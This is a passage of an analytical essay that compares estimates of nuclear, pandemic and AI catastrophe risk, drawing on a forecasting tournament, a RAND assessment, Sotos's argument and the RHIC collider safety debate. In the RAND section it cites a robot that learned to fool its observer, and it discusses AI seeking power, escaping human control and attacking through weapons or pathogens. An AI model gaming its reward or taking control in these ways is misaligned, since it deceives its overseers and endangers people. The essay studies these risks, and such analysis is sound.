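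The tournament's format may partly explain why the disagreement persisted. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described waiting a week or more for replies, reading hasty notes by anonymous teammates and losing motivation. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the underlying assumptions. But the gap was even wider at the start of a smaller follow-up, for which the institute chose 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and tried to find the roots of their disagreement. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160, so a compromise figure would represent neither group's view.

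### People who fear one danger tend to fear the others

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risk. This could be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly should worry more about all three. But the pattern could also come from temperament, or from how a person uses small percentages. Clancy, an economist who used the tournament to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics, treats it as a sign of "pessimism bias" and as one reason to trust the superforecasters more. He gives about three-to-one odds that they are right rather than the experts.

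A forecaster's general pessimism distorts the comparison between risks less than it distorts the individual estimates. If she overstates every risk by a factor of three, the benefit of halving nuclear and biological risk and the harm of doubling superintelligence risk both triple, so whichever was larger remains larger. If she instead overstates every risk by one percentage point, the halving removes one more point (half a point each from nuclear and biological risk) and the doubling adds one more point, so the net result is unchanged. One person's three estimates can therefore help decide whether to accept the trade even when none of them is reliable.

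The protection disappears when the estimates come from different people. For catastrophe, combining the superforecasters' AI figure with the experts' other two gives a gain of 3.4 points, while combining the experts' AI figure with the superforecasters' other two gives a loss of 9.6. Both results mostly reflect the difference in general pessimism between the groups. The expert columns have a milder form of this problem, because each row comes from different specialists, who may each fear their own subject most. There is little sign of this for nuclear catastrophe, where participants who specialised in other fields also gave a median of 8%.

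The experts are more pessimistic than the superforecasters about all three risks, but especially about AI, which is why the trade is a small gain on the superforecasters' figures and a large loss on the experts'. The experts' catastrophe figure is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI, 3.75 times for engineered pathogens and only twice for nuclear weapons. Even if we trust the superforecasters more, the trade can still come out as a loss. Clancy gave three-to-one odds in their favour on biological risk. If we apply those odds to all the catastrophe figures, the superforecasters' 0.27-point gain and the experts' 6.5-point loss average out to a loss of 1.4 points.

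For extinction, by contrast, the trade fails by a wide margin on both groups' figures. Even the 16 superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, about twice the break-even of 0.042% implied by the full superforecaster group's medians for nuclear and pathogen risk. The best scorers tended to give lower estimates for every danger, so their own break-even was probably lower still.

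All the extinction figures are also in a range that people have almost no practice estimating. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude, according to a reader of the full report. An employee of the institute replied that trained forecasters were probably much less susceptible, which seems right, but nobody had tested the effect on them. If the wording changed all three estimates by the same factor, the result of the trade would stay the same. But it might have changed them by different factors, since the AI experts had held opinions about AI for years and may have had no settled number for pandemics.

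### How the forecasts have fared

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results, and the clearest error was about AI. Both groups had underestimated its progress, the superforecasters more so:

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
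|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A general reluctance to expect technical progress does not explain this, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

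*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended existing trends. Before these results appeared, Clancy had cited what he called scant evidence on track records as another reason to prefer the superforecasters. The results weaken that reason, at least for AI.

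These results don't show that the experts are right about the danger. Predicting a test score takes different knowledge from predicting what a very capable system would do to humanity, and the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk. But the superforecasters had doubted that advanced AI would come soon, and their conditional answers show that they would have raised their risk estimates had they been more confident that it would. Their estimate for an AI catastrophe needs to rise only from 2.13% to 2.4%, or by about an eighth, for the trade to stop being a net gain. A modest revision in light of events after October 2022 would be enough, unless they also raised their nuclear or pathogen estimates.

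We can learn much less from the record about nuclear and biological risk. The superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. No such attack took place, which was likely whether the true chance was 0.1% or 10%. The questions that end in 2030 will further test the forecasters' views of AI. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

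### Individual estimates of AI risk

Individual researchers and organisations also publish figures for AI risk, often higher than the tournament's. Putting one of them into the formula in place of 2.13% or 0.38% would usually be a mistake, as shown by several that Hadshar lists beside the tournament's results.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate has the most visible working. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically by 2070, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each step assumes the ones before it, so

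$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.14$$

Carlsmith's 14% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is hard to compare with the AI experts' 12% chance of a catastrophe, even though the numbers are close. The tournament defines a catastrophe by deaths, and a disaster could cost a trillion dollars and kill hardly anyone. Carlsmith's period also ends thirty years before the tournament's.

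Hadshar infers a 5.8% risk by 2070 from views published by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, but this includes futures in which people survive with drastically reduced prospects. Metaculus users, who are not divided into superforecasters and experts, gave 1.9% for extinction by 2100. The lowest estimate on the list is 0.0005% by 2120, from Fodor's critique of Ord. Ord's own estimate for the same century is 10%, which is 20,000 times higher.

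An AI researcher who says that the risk from AI is 10% also seldom estimates the chance of a nuclear or biological catastrophe on the same definition and over the same years, so readers usually can't compare her forecasts with each other. Comparing her figure with the superforecasters' break-even of 2.4% would make the trade look terrible, but if she is simply more pessimistic than they are, her own break-even might be 10% too.

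## The US government's assessment of six catastrophes

The researchers who compared catastrophes for the US government decided not to give numerical estimates for most of them, unlike participants in the forecasting tournament, who had to give one for every danger.

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with bipartisan support (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment, and the Secretary to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* now defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide, without setting a minimum number of deaths. It limits "existential risk" to human extinction, so a permanent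 dictatorship, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe, falls outside that definition.

Congress gave pandemics, nuclear war and "emerging technologies" as examples of threats, but did not name AI separately. Genetic engineering is also an emerging technology, so a laboratory-made plague could fall under two of these examples.

RAND, an American research organization, carried out the assessment through a centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It covers engineered pathogens under pandemics and AI in its own chapter.

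### How the six hazards compare

For each hazard, the researchers asked how a catastrophe could happen, what its effects would be, how good the evidence was and whether the risk would change over the next decade. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social and economic breakdown, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They included the last three because a disaster that killed few people could still stop society from functioning.

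| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No estimate | Worsens other catastrophes, disrupts society, may disempower people | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an uncertain amount |
| Asteroids and comets | A 3-kilometre object about every 10 million years | Possible extinction | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or falling |
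| Nuclear war | Others' estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | No estimate | Widespread death and illness | Strong that natural outbreaks will increase, little on accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
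| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 per year | Damaged ecosystems, social instability, deaths | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on timing and global effects | Constant |

The firmest estimates of likelihood are for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which the trade would not affect. RAND's researchers gave no estimate of their own for any of the three risks it would change. They thought the evidence was too thin, and the processes differed so much that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They found the least evidence on AI and engineered pathogens, the risks that matter most to the trade on Ord's figures.

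They did list other people's estimates, and a reader could reach opposite conclusions by choosing among them. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 found a median probability of 5% that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, while a similar survey in 2019 found 2%. Doubling a 5% risk would add five percentage points. The mathematician Martin Hellman's estimate for large-scale nuclear war, about 1% a year, comes to 54% by 2100. Halving that would remove 27 points, so the trade would reduce risk by 22 points even without any reduction in biological risk. With the tournament experts' 8% for nuclear catastrophe, halving nuclear risk would remove four points, one fewer than doubling AI risk would add. Neither calculation is sound, because the nuclear estimates count wars that most of humanity might survive. The list also gives Ord's nuclear estimate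 of 1 in 1,000 as 0.01%, when it should be 0.1%.

The summary is more alarming about nuclear war than the chapter behind it. According to the summary, ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction. In the chapter, the researchers conclude that no plausible use of past or current arsenals would do so, and that someone would probably have to build and use weapons for that purpose. The chapter is the better source for estimating the risk of extinction. The treatment of AI is also inconsistent. One table lists its risk as increasing, but according to the accompanying text, the change is too uncertain to determine with any confidence.

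### AI as a cause of other catastrophes

Willis and colleagues treat AI differently from the other hazards because, unlike an asteroid or a virus, it has no physical effect of its own and must act through something else. They therefore describe it mainly as making existing dangers worse, either because malicious people use it or because a system with influence over something important pursues the wrong goal. In a 2017 experiment, for example, researchers rewarded a robot whenever a human observer thought its hand had grasped a ball. The robot learned to place the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked the same to the observer.

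According to the assessment, the least likely way for AI to start a nuclear war is for a badly designed system to set off a weapon by itself. It is more plausible that a system advising a leader could report an attack that is not happening, and that the leader could retaliate. A government might also strike first because it overestimates AI's ability to locate all its enemy's weapons. The assessment also raises the concern that AI could help people design pathogens that cause pandemics, although those people would still need the skill and equipment to make them.

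These events would all be nuclear wars or pandemics, so a full estimate of nuclear and biological risk should already include them. The remaining risk is mostly that humans lose control of very capable AI. The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, and considered its likelihood over a century unknowable. They also thought it unclear how losing control would lead to a catastrophe.

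The support for the 30-year judgement is weak. The two works the researchers cite for it are about whether AI could be conscious and whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly. An AI system could take control without being conscious, and abilities that improve gradually can still become dangerous. A lack of evidence also does not make the probability zero, and the researchers warn elsewhere against confusing low confidence with low probability. The distinction matters here because doubling a risk of zero adds no risk, so anyone who put superintelligence risk at zero would accept the trade however small the nuclear and biological risks were.

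### Where to count a plague released by AI

In the earlier invented example, the trade gained or lost depending on whether we counted an AI-assisted plague under biology or under AI. To see how much the choice matters in general, let $x$ be the probability that an AI system designs and releases a pathogen, and let $N$, $B$ and $S$ now cover only the other nuclear, biological and superintelligence catastrophes. If we count the plague under biology, the trade halves its probability, and the net gain is

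$$\frac{N+B}{2} - S + \frac{x}{2}$$

If we count it under AI, the trade doubles its probability, and the net gain is

$$\frac{N+B}{2} - S - x$$

The difference is $1.5x$, so each percentage point of risk that we reclassify from biology to AI makes the trade look 1.5 percentage points worse, even though the actual risk is the same.

That is enough to reverse the tournament's one favourable result, the 0.27-point gain on the superforecasters' catastrophe figures. The gain would disappear if 0.18 points of their pathogen figure came from plagues released by AI and we moved those points to the AI figure. Ord's result is harder to reverse, because the trade loses 8.3 points on his figures. It would break even only if about 5.5 of the 10 points he gives to AI came from plagues and we counted them under biology instead.

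Where the plague belongs depends on how the policy affects its probability. A plague of this kind occurs only if an AI system tries to release one and defences fail to stop it. If the policy doubles the chance of an attempt and halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, the probability remains $x$. The net gain is then $(N+B)/2 - S$, which lies between the two earlier results, so neither label gives the right answer in this case.

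### Sotos's argument that superintelligence adds little risk

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, similarly separates whoever starts a catastrophe from the means of causing it. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that an intelligence with no connection to the outside world is harmless, however clever or malicious it is. It can do damage only through what he calls peripheral systems, which include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and even words. Stalin, who was not a superintelligence, could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he had the Soviet security apparatus, but he could not have done so in Switzerland.

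People can already use many of these systems, often with the help of software that is superhuman at only one or two tasks. Sotos therefore sees the first superintelligence as one more addition to a long list of people who could end civilization. Suppose $n$ people could each do so with probability $p$ per year. The median time until one of them succeeds is approximately

$$\frac{\ln 2}{np}$$

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million yearly chance for each, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

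The small effect comes from assuming that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos recognizes that it might be more dangerous, and shows that an agent 100 times as dangerous counts as 100 biologists. He also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which is equivalent to 50,000 biologists. He dismisses this case because he thinks 50,000 people with that ability would be a more immediate and more probable danger. But if we add such a superintelligence to his world of 3,000 biologists, the median falls from 231 years to about 13. His 5% comes from a survey in which researchers gave that chance of a superintelligence killing a billion people within 92 years. Spreading that risk evenly over the 92 years, and treating such a disaster as the end of civilization, would still lower the median by about 36 years.

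Sotos's estimates of human danger are also very high. His example with 3,000 biologists implies a 26% chance of collapse over a century, about eight times Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics (though the outcomes differ slightly, since Sotos includes any profound loss of technology). He suggests that 180,000 people may have the relevant expertise, because about that many wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. At one in a million each, civilization would have had a median of 3.8 years left, and only about a 40% chance of lasting the five years since he wrote. Its survival is mild evidence that he overestimated the number of capable people or the danger from each of them. He offers little support for the one-in-a-million figure beyond saying that it is probably too low.

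Another of Sotos's arguments holds even if superintelligence is more powerful than a biologist. If people already have a 99% chance of destroying civilization within 20 years, even a murderous superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. This is correct, but it works only while the human risk is near 100%. If a policy in Sotos's scenario made biotechnology safer and halved that risk to 49.5%, superintelligence could add up to 50.5 points, so its danger would matter much more.

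His division between agents and means still helps the case for the trade. If a superintelligence would attack us with nuclear weapons or pathogens, then securing warheads and laboratories would protect us from it as well as from people. Let $f$ be the share of superintelligence risk that depends on those two means, and suppose that the policy makes them half as effective for AI as well as for human attackers. Doubling the chance of an attack then leaves this part of the risk unchanged, and only the remaining share, $1-f$, doubles. Counting only human-caused disasters in $N$ and $B$, the trade gains if

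$$(1-f)\,S < \frac{N+B}{2}$$

If every superintelligence catastrophe had to involve nuclear weapons or pathogens, $f$ would be 1 and the trade would always be a net gain. With Ord's figures, $f$ would have to exceed 83% for the trade to be a net gain, if we treat his nuclear and pandemic estimates as estimates of human-caused risk. With the tournament experts' catastrophe figures, it would have to exceed 54%.

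It is hard to say whether the true share is that high. Sotos lists other possible means, including robots, nanotechnology and attacks on the internet systems that supply food and water. He argues that a superintelligence would not need to invent new weapons if people left the old ones unprotected. But protecting them would give it a reason to look for alternatives. He is more convincing when he argues that even a brilliant plan may need physical things that take time to make, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, and that people might use that time to stop the plan.

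The break-even also depends heavily on how the policy lowers nuclear and biological risk. Better locks on warheads could hinder both people and AI. A treaty that eased tensions between nuclear powers could make a deliberate war less likely without making the weapons harder for an AI system to misuse. For a policy like the treaty, $f$ gives no protection, so the original break-even applies.

### Public rankings and proportional thinking

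The British public ranks these dangers very differently from Ord. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI. Someone who worries about nuclear war and pandemics but never thinks of AI might well find the trade appealing. But the survey mainly measures which dangers come to mind, and it doesn't show how much more likely people consider one danger than another.

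People's reactions to a danger also depend on more than its size. Willis and colleagues report that hazards generally seem riskier when people dread them and believe that experts understand them well. Nuclear war fits that description better than superintelligence does. They also discuss what the psychologist Paul Slovic calls "psychic numbing", the tendency to react less to each further increase in a disaster's size. Slovic quotes the Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one person in trouble but talked with a smile about the destruction of cities.

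This kind of numbing could distort the severity weights. On the superforecasters' figures, the trade was beneficial only if extinction was less than 1.8 times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors. Someone who feels that eight billion deaths are hardly worse than one billion might accept that ratio without noticing how much it implies.

It could also distort how people judge probabilities, although Slovic was writing about numbers of deaths. If people react to proportional changes, a rise from 1% to 2% feels as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Halving one risk would then seem to cancel out doubling another, whatever their initial sizes. The trade halves two risks and doubles only one, so it would seem worthwhile even to someone who knew all three figures.

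The words "halve" and "double" make this mistake more likely because they leave out the starting risks. On Ord's figures, the trade would save about 17 of every 1,000 possible futures from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but lose another 100 to AI.

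## Particle colliders and the argument from larger existing risks

Someone who thinks the risk of nuclear war is already large might accept an added risk from superintelligence if it is smaller. People at two physics laboratories discussed similar reasoning around 2000, when they had to decide whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth.

### The strangelet scare

Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The best-known fear about it was that the collisions might produce "strangelets". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek raised this possibility while trying to reassure people about black holes. He thought a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but the press took it up. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific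 Risks* (2008) recounts that the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth" and reported that Brookhaven's director had appointed a committee to investigate.

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks. If it were stable and negatively charged, it would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, grow, and attract another, perhaps until it had consumed the planet. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons like any other nucleus and do no harm.

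Wilczek was one of the four physicists who wrote the committee's report. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster could happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to matter, those lumps are negatively charged, and collisions can make them. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely, and the committee considered the danger "firmly excluded" by physical theory alone.

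### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

The physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If even a tiny fraction had produced dangerous strangelets that survived, the Moon would have turned into strange matter.

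Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw a possible gap in this argument. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus could move so fast that later collisions would tear it apart, but one made when two collider beams meet head-on could be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in supernova-like explosions. They calculated from the number of observed supernovae that the chance of making a slow strangelet was below $10^{-19}$ per collision. With $2\times10^{10}$ collisions a year, the chance of disaster would be below $2\times10^{-9}$ a year, or $2\times10^{-8}$ over the planned ten years.

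The bounds depend on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. The last column gives the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as the bound allows, with a world population of six billion:

| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron at the older accelerator's energies | $2\times10^{-11}$ | 0.12 |
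| Moon: iron hitting iron at RHIC's energies | $10^{-5}$ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron at the older accelerator's energies | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 12,000 |
| Stars: rapid destruction | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 120 |
| Stars: destruction over up to a billion years | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 12,000 |

The Moon's survival gave no useful bound for gold hitting iron at RHIC's energies, the closest match to the experiment. The stellar bounds also would not cover a strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second, since it could vanish before reaching a star but still last long enough in the laboratory to start growing. Jaffe and colleagues considered this contrived, but admitted that no purely empirical bound was wholly satisfactory. Kent (2000) examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and noted that they did not affect the theoretical case for safety.

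All the figures are upper limits, so they are compatible with a true risk of zero, which is what current theory implies. They assume a ten-year run with about 200 billion collisions, but RHIC had made more than 300 trillion by the time it closed in February 2026, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider goes out with a bang* (2026). Some of those were between protons, so we can't just multiply the bounds by 1,500, but the bounds for the full run should be higher than the published ones. The Earth's survival is little evidence of which bound was right, since it would probably have survived even if the risk had equalled the highest of them.

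### Kent's calculation

The physicist Adrian Kent objected that nobody had asked how small the risk needed to be. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the probability of disaster by the number of people it would kill. For the main stellar bound, this gives

$$2\times10^{-8} \times 6\times10^{9} = 120$$

expected deaths. If killing six billion people is at least six billion times as bad as killing one, and if society is not fond of gambling with lives, a risk at this level is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC on those terms. The leader of a CERN panel on the question, Alvaro de Rújula, called multiplying the probability by the world's population "absurd". But without some such calculation, it is hard to say why a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone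 is worse than the same chance of killing one person.

Kent also found errors in the reassurances. Dar and colleagues had said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At their bound of $2\times10^{-9}$ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the committee's report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The committee removed such claims after Kent's criticism, and explicitly declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation on the basis of the revised report.

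To find an acceptable level, Kent turned to British rules for nuclear waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so the same standard would require a risk below about $10^{-15}$ a year. This counts only people now alive. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with lifespans of a century, the number of lives at stake would be

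$$\frac{10^{10}\times10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{17}$$

That is ten million times as many as the ten billion in a single generation, which lowers the limit to about $10^{-22}$ a year.

The first limit follows from the waste rules if we accept Kent's way of scaling them, but other activities might suggest a less strict standard. The limit also leaves out benefits. Kent accepted that research at RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saved many lives, and that the chance of this might not be small compared with $10^{-15}$. He argued that a benefit could make the risk worth taking but would not make it negligible, and the public had heard that it was negligible.

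An earlier case shows how much a strong reason can raise the level of risk people accept. Before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have cancelled the tests if the chance exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too high. But if Compton meant it, he was willing to accept a risk about three billion times Kent's yearly limit to obtain the bomb during a world war.

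### The argument of dominant risk

One defence of RHIC, which Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, was that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than existing risks or, in a stricter version, smaller than the natural risks we can't avoid. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every hundred million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some chance of survival, Kent put the yearly extinction risk at between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$. Under the "asteroid test", a new risk is therefore acceptable if it is below about $10^{-9}$ a year. Of the five bounds in the table, only the first is strict enough to show that RHIC passes this test. The main stellar bound is too weak by a factor of two.

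Kent objected that one risk does not normally justify adding another, especially to people who have not agreed to it. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many more die naturally. He also noted that asteroid risk may be avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, uses the term "sheer size fallacy" for the general mistake of arguing that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than one they already accept.

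The test also fails when several projects use it. A thousand experiments could each pass by adding a risk of just under $10^{-9}$ a year, but together they would add nearly $10^{-6}$. A society could also justify more new risk if it had done less about asteroids or nuclear weapons.

The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and that of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. By the argument of dominant risk, a project that doubled the AI risk would be acceptable, because the extra 2.13 points are fewer than the existing 4 points of nuclear risk. But if the project did nothing about nuclear war or pandemics, the total risk would rise by 2.13 points. Under the trade, which adds the same AI risk but also halves nuclear and engineered-pathogen risk, the total falls by 0.27 points.

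A large nuclear risk strengthens the case for building superintelligence only because halving a large risk removes more risk than halving a small one. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to show that superintelligence would lower the other risks.

There must also be no safer way to achieve the same reduction. If governments could halve nuclear risk through arms control without affecting AI, doubling superintelligence risk would be avoidable in Kent's sense. The trade would then be worse than arms control, even if it were a net gain.

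Kent's own limit of $10^{-15}$ can't settle whether to make the trade either, because every option exceeds it. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, about $10^{-5}$ a year, is ten billion times higher, and his estimate for AI is higher still. A strict limit on new risks would forbid the trade, but refusing it would leave people exposed to a nuclear risk that also exceeds the limit, so we still have to compare the options.

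### Consent and who bears the risk

A count of expected deaths doesn't show who bears a risk or who benefits from it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of a person who does something dangerous to earn a fortune. It matters whether she endangers herself or somebody else, even if the danger is the same size. RHIC looks bad by this standard, because everyone on Earth would have borne the risk, while the most immediate benefits went to people who wanted to study nuclear matter.

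The trade may be fairer because the people exposed to superintelligence would also be safer from war and disease, but they might not benefit equally. Suppose half of humanity lives near likely nuclear targets and faces a 10% chance of dying in a nuclear war, while the other half faces a 1% chance. Everyone also faces a 2% chance of dying because of superintelligence, and we ignore pandemics. If the trade halves the nuclear risk and doubles the superintelligence risk, the first group's total risk falls from 12% to 9%, while the second group's rises from 3% to 4.5%. Average risk falls by 0.75 percentage points, so the trade saves lives in expectation, but it puts half of humanity in more danger.

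If nobody may face extra danger without agreeing to it, the second group can veto the trade. That rule seems too strict, because the first group did not agree to live under the threat of nuclear war either, and a veto would leave them under that threat. It might be better to compensate the second group, for example by giving them more of the benefits of the new technology, though this would do them little good if superintelligence killed them. At least, the first group's government should not be able to decide alone.

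Consent is less able to justify a trade that raises total risk. On Ord's figures, the trade adds about eight percentage points. Even if every adult accepted that increase for the sake of wealth or medical progress, children and future generations could not consent to it. The British waste rules that Kent used require protecting future people at least as well as people now. Considering who bears the risk can therefore justify refusing a trade that lowers total risk, but it is much harder to use it to justify accepting one that raises total risk.

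Kent also worried about who sets the standard for acceptable risk. At Brookhaven, scientists chosen by the laboratory judged the danger of its own collider. He wanted society to agree on risk limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. These safeguards would matter at least as much for a company that hoped to profit from building superintelligence.

### When the safety argument is wrong

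A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ be the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second is the corresponding product for a flawed argument. A safety report normally gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the risk if the argument is sound.

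Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times10^{-6}$$

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the original calculation more precise would barely help, but an independent argument for the same conclusion could, because both would then have to fail.

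A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Even Kent's critique originally doubled one of the committee's bounds by mistake, an error he corrected in 2015.

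A more serious flaw in RHIC's safety case was that it relied on the survival of the Earth and Moon. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would find that their own world had survived, because nobody would be left to observe the others. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using the ages of planets, and put the risk from accelerators below $10^{-12}$ a year.

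The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues thought it would be bold to put this below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's more powerful machine, without a substantial argument. That may be too cautious. A mistake in a calculation about the Moon does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist, as Jaffe and colleagues stressed, and a disaster would still require several other unlikely things to be true. But the formula makes extremely small figures hard to defend. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the chances of a flaw and of a disaster given a flaw were each one in a trillion, their product would be $10^{-24}$, ten million billion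 times higher than that bound.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders and AI are different because there is a proposed mechanism by which building them, rather than not building them, could cause disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

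The same correction can be made to Grilo's very low estimate of extinction risk from nuclear war, but it makes a negligible difference to the trade. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance that Ord's nuclear figure is right instead, halving the nuclear risk would reduce the chance of extinction over a century by only about 0.00005 percentage points.

Very low AI estimates are more sensitive to the correction, because the alternative estimates are so much higher. Take Fodor's 0.0005% for AI and the superforecasters' extinction figures for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Then give Ord's figures a 1% chance of being right for all three:

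| Danger | Original estimate | With a 1% chance that Ord is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.043% |
| AI | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| Result of the trade | gains 0.04 points | loses 0.04 points |

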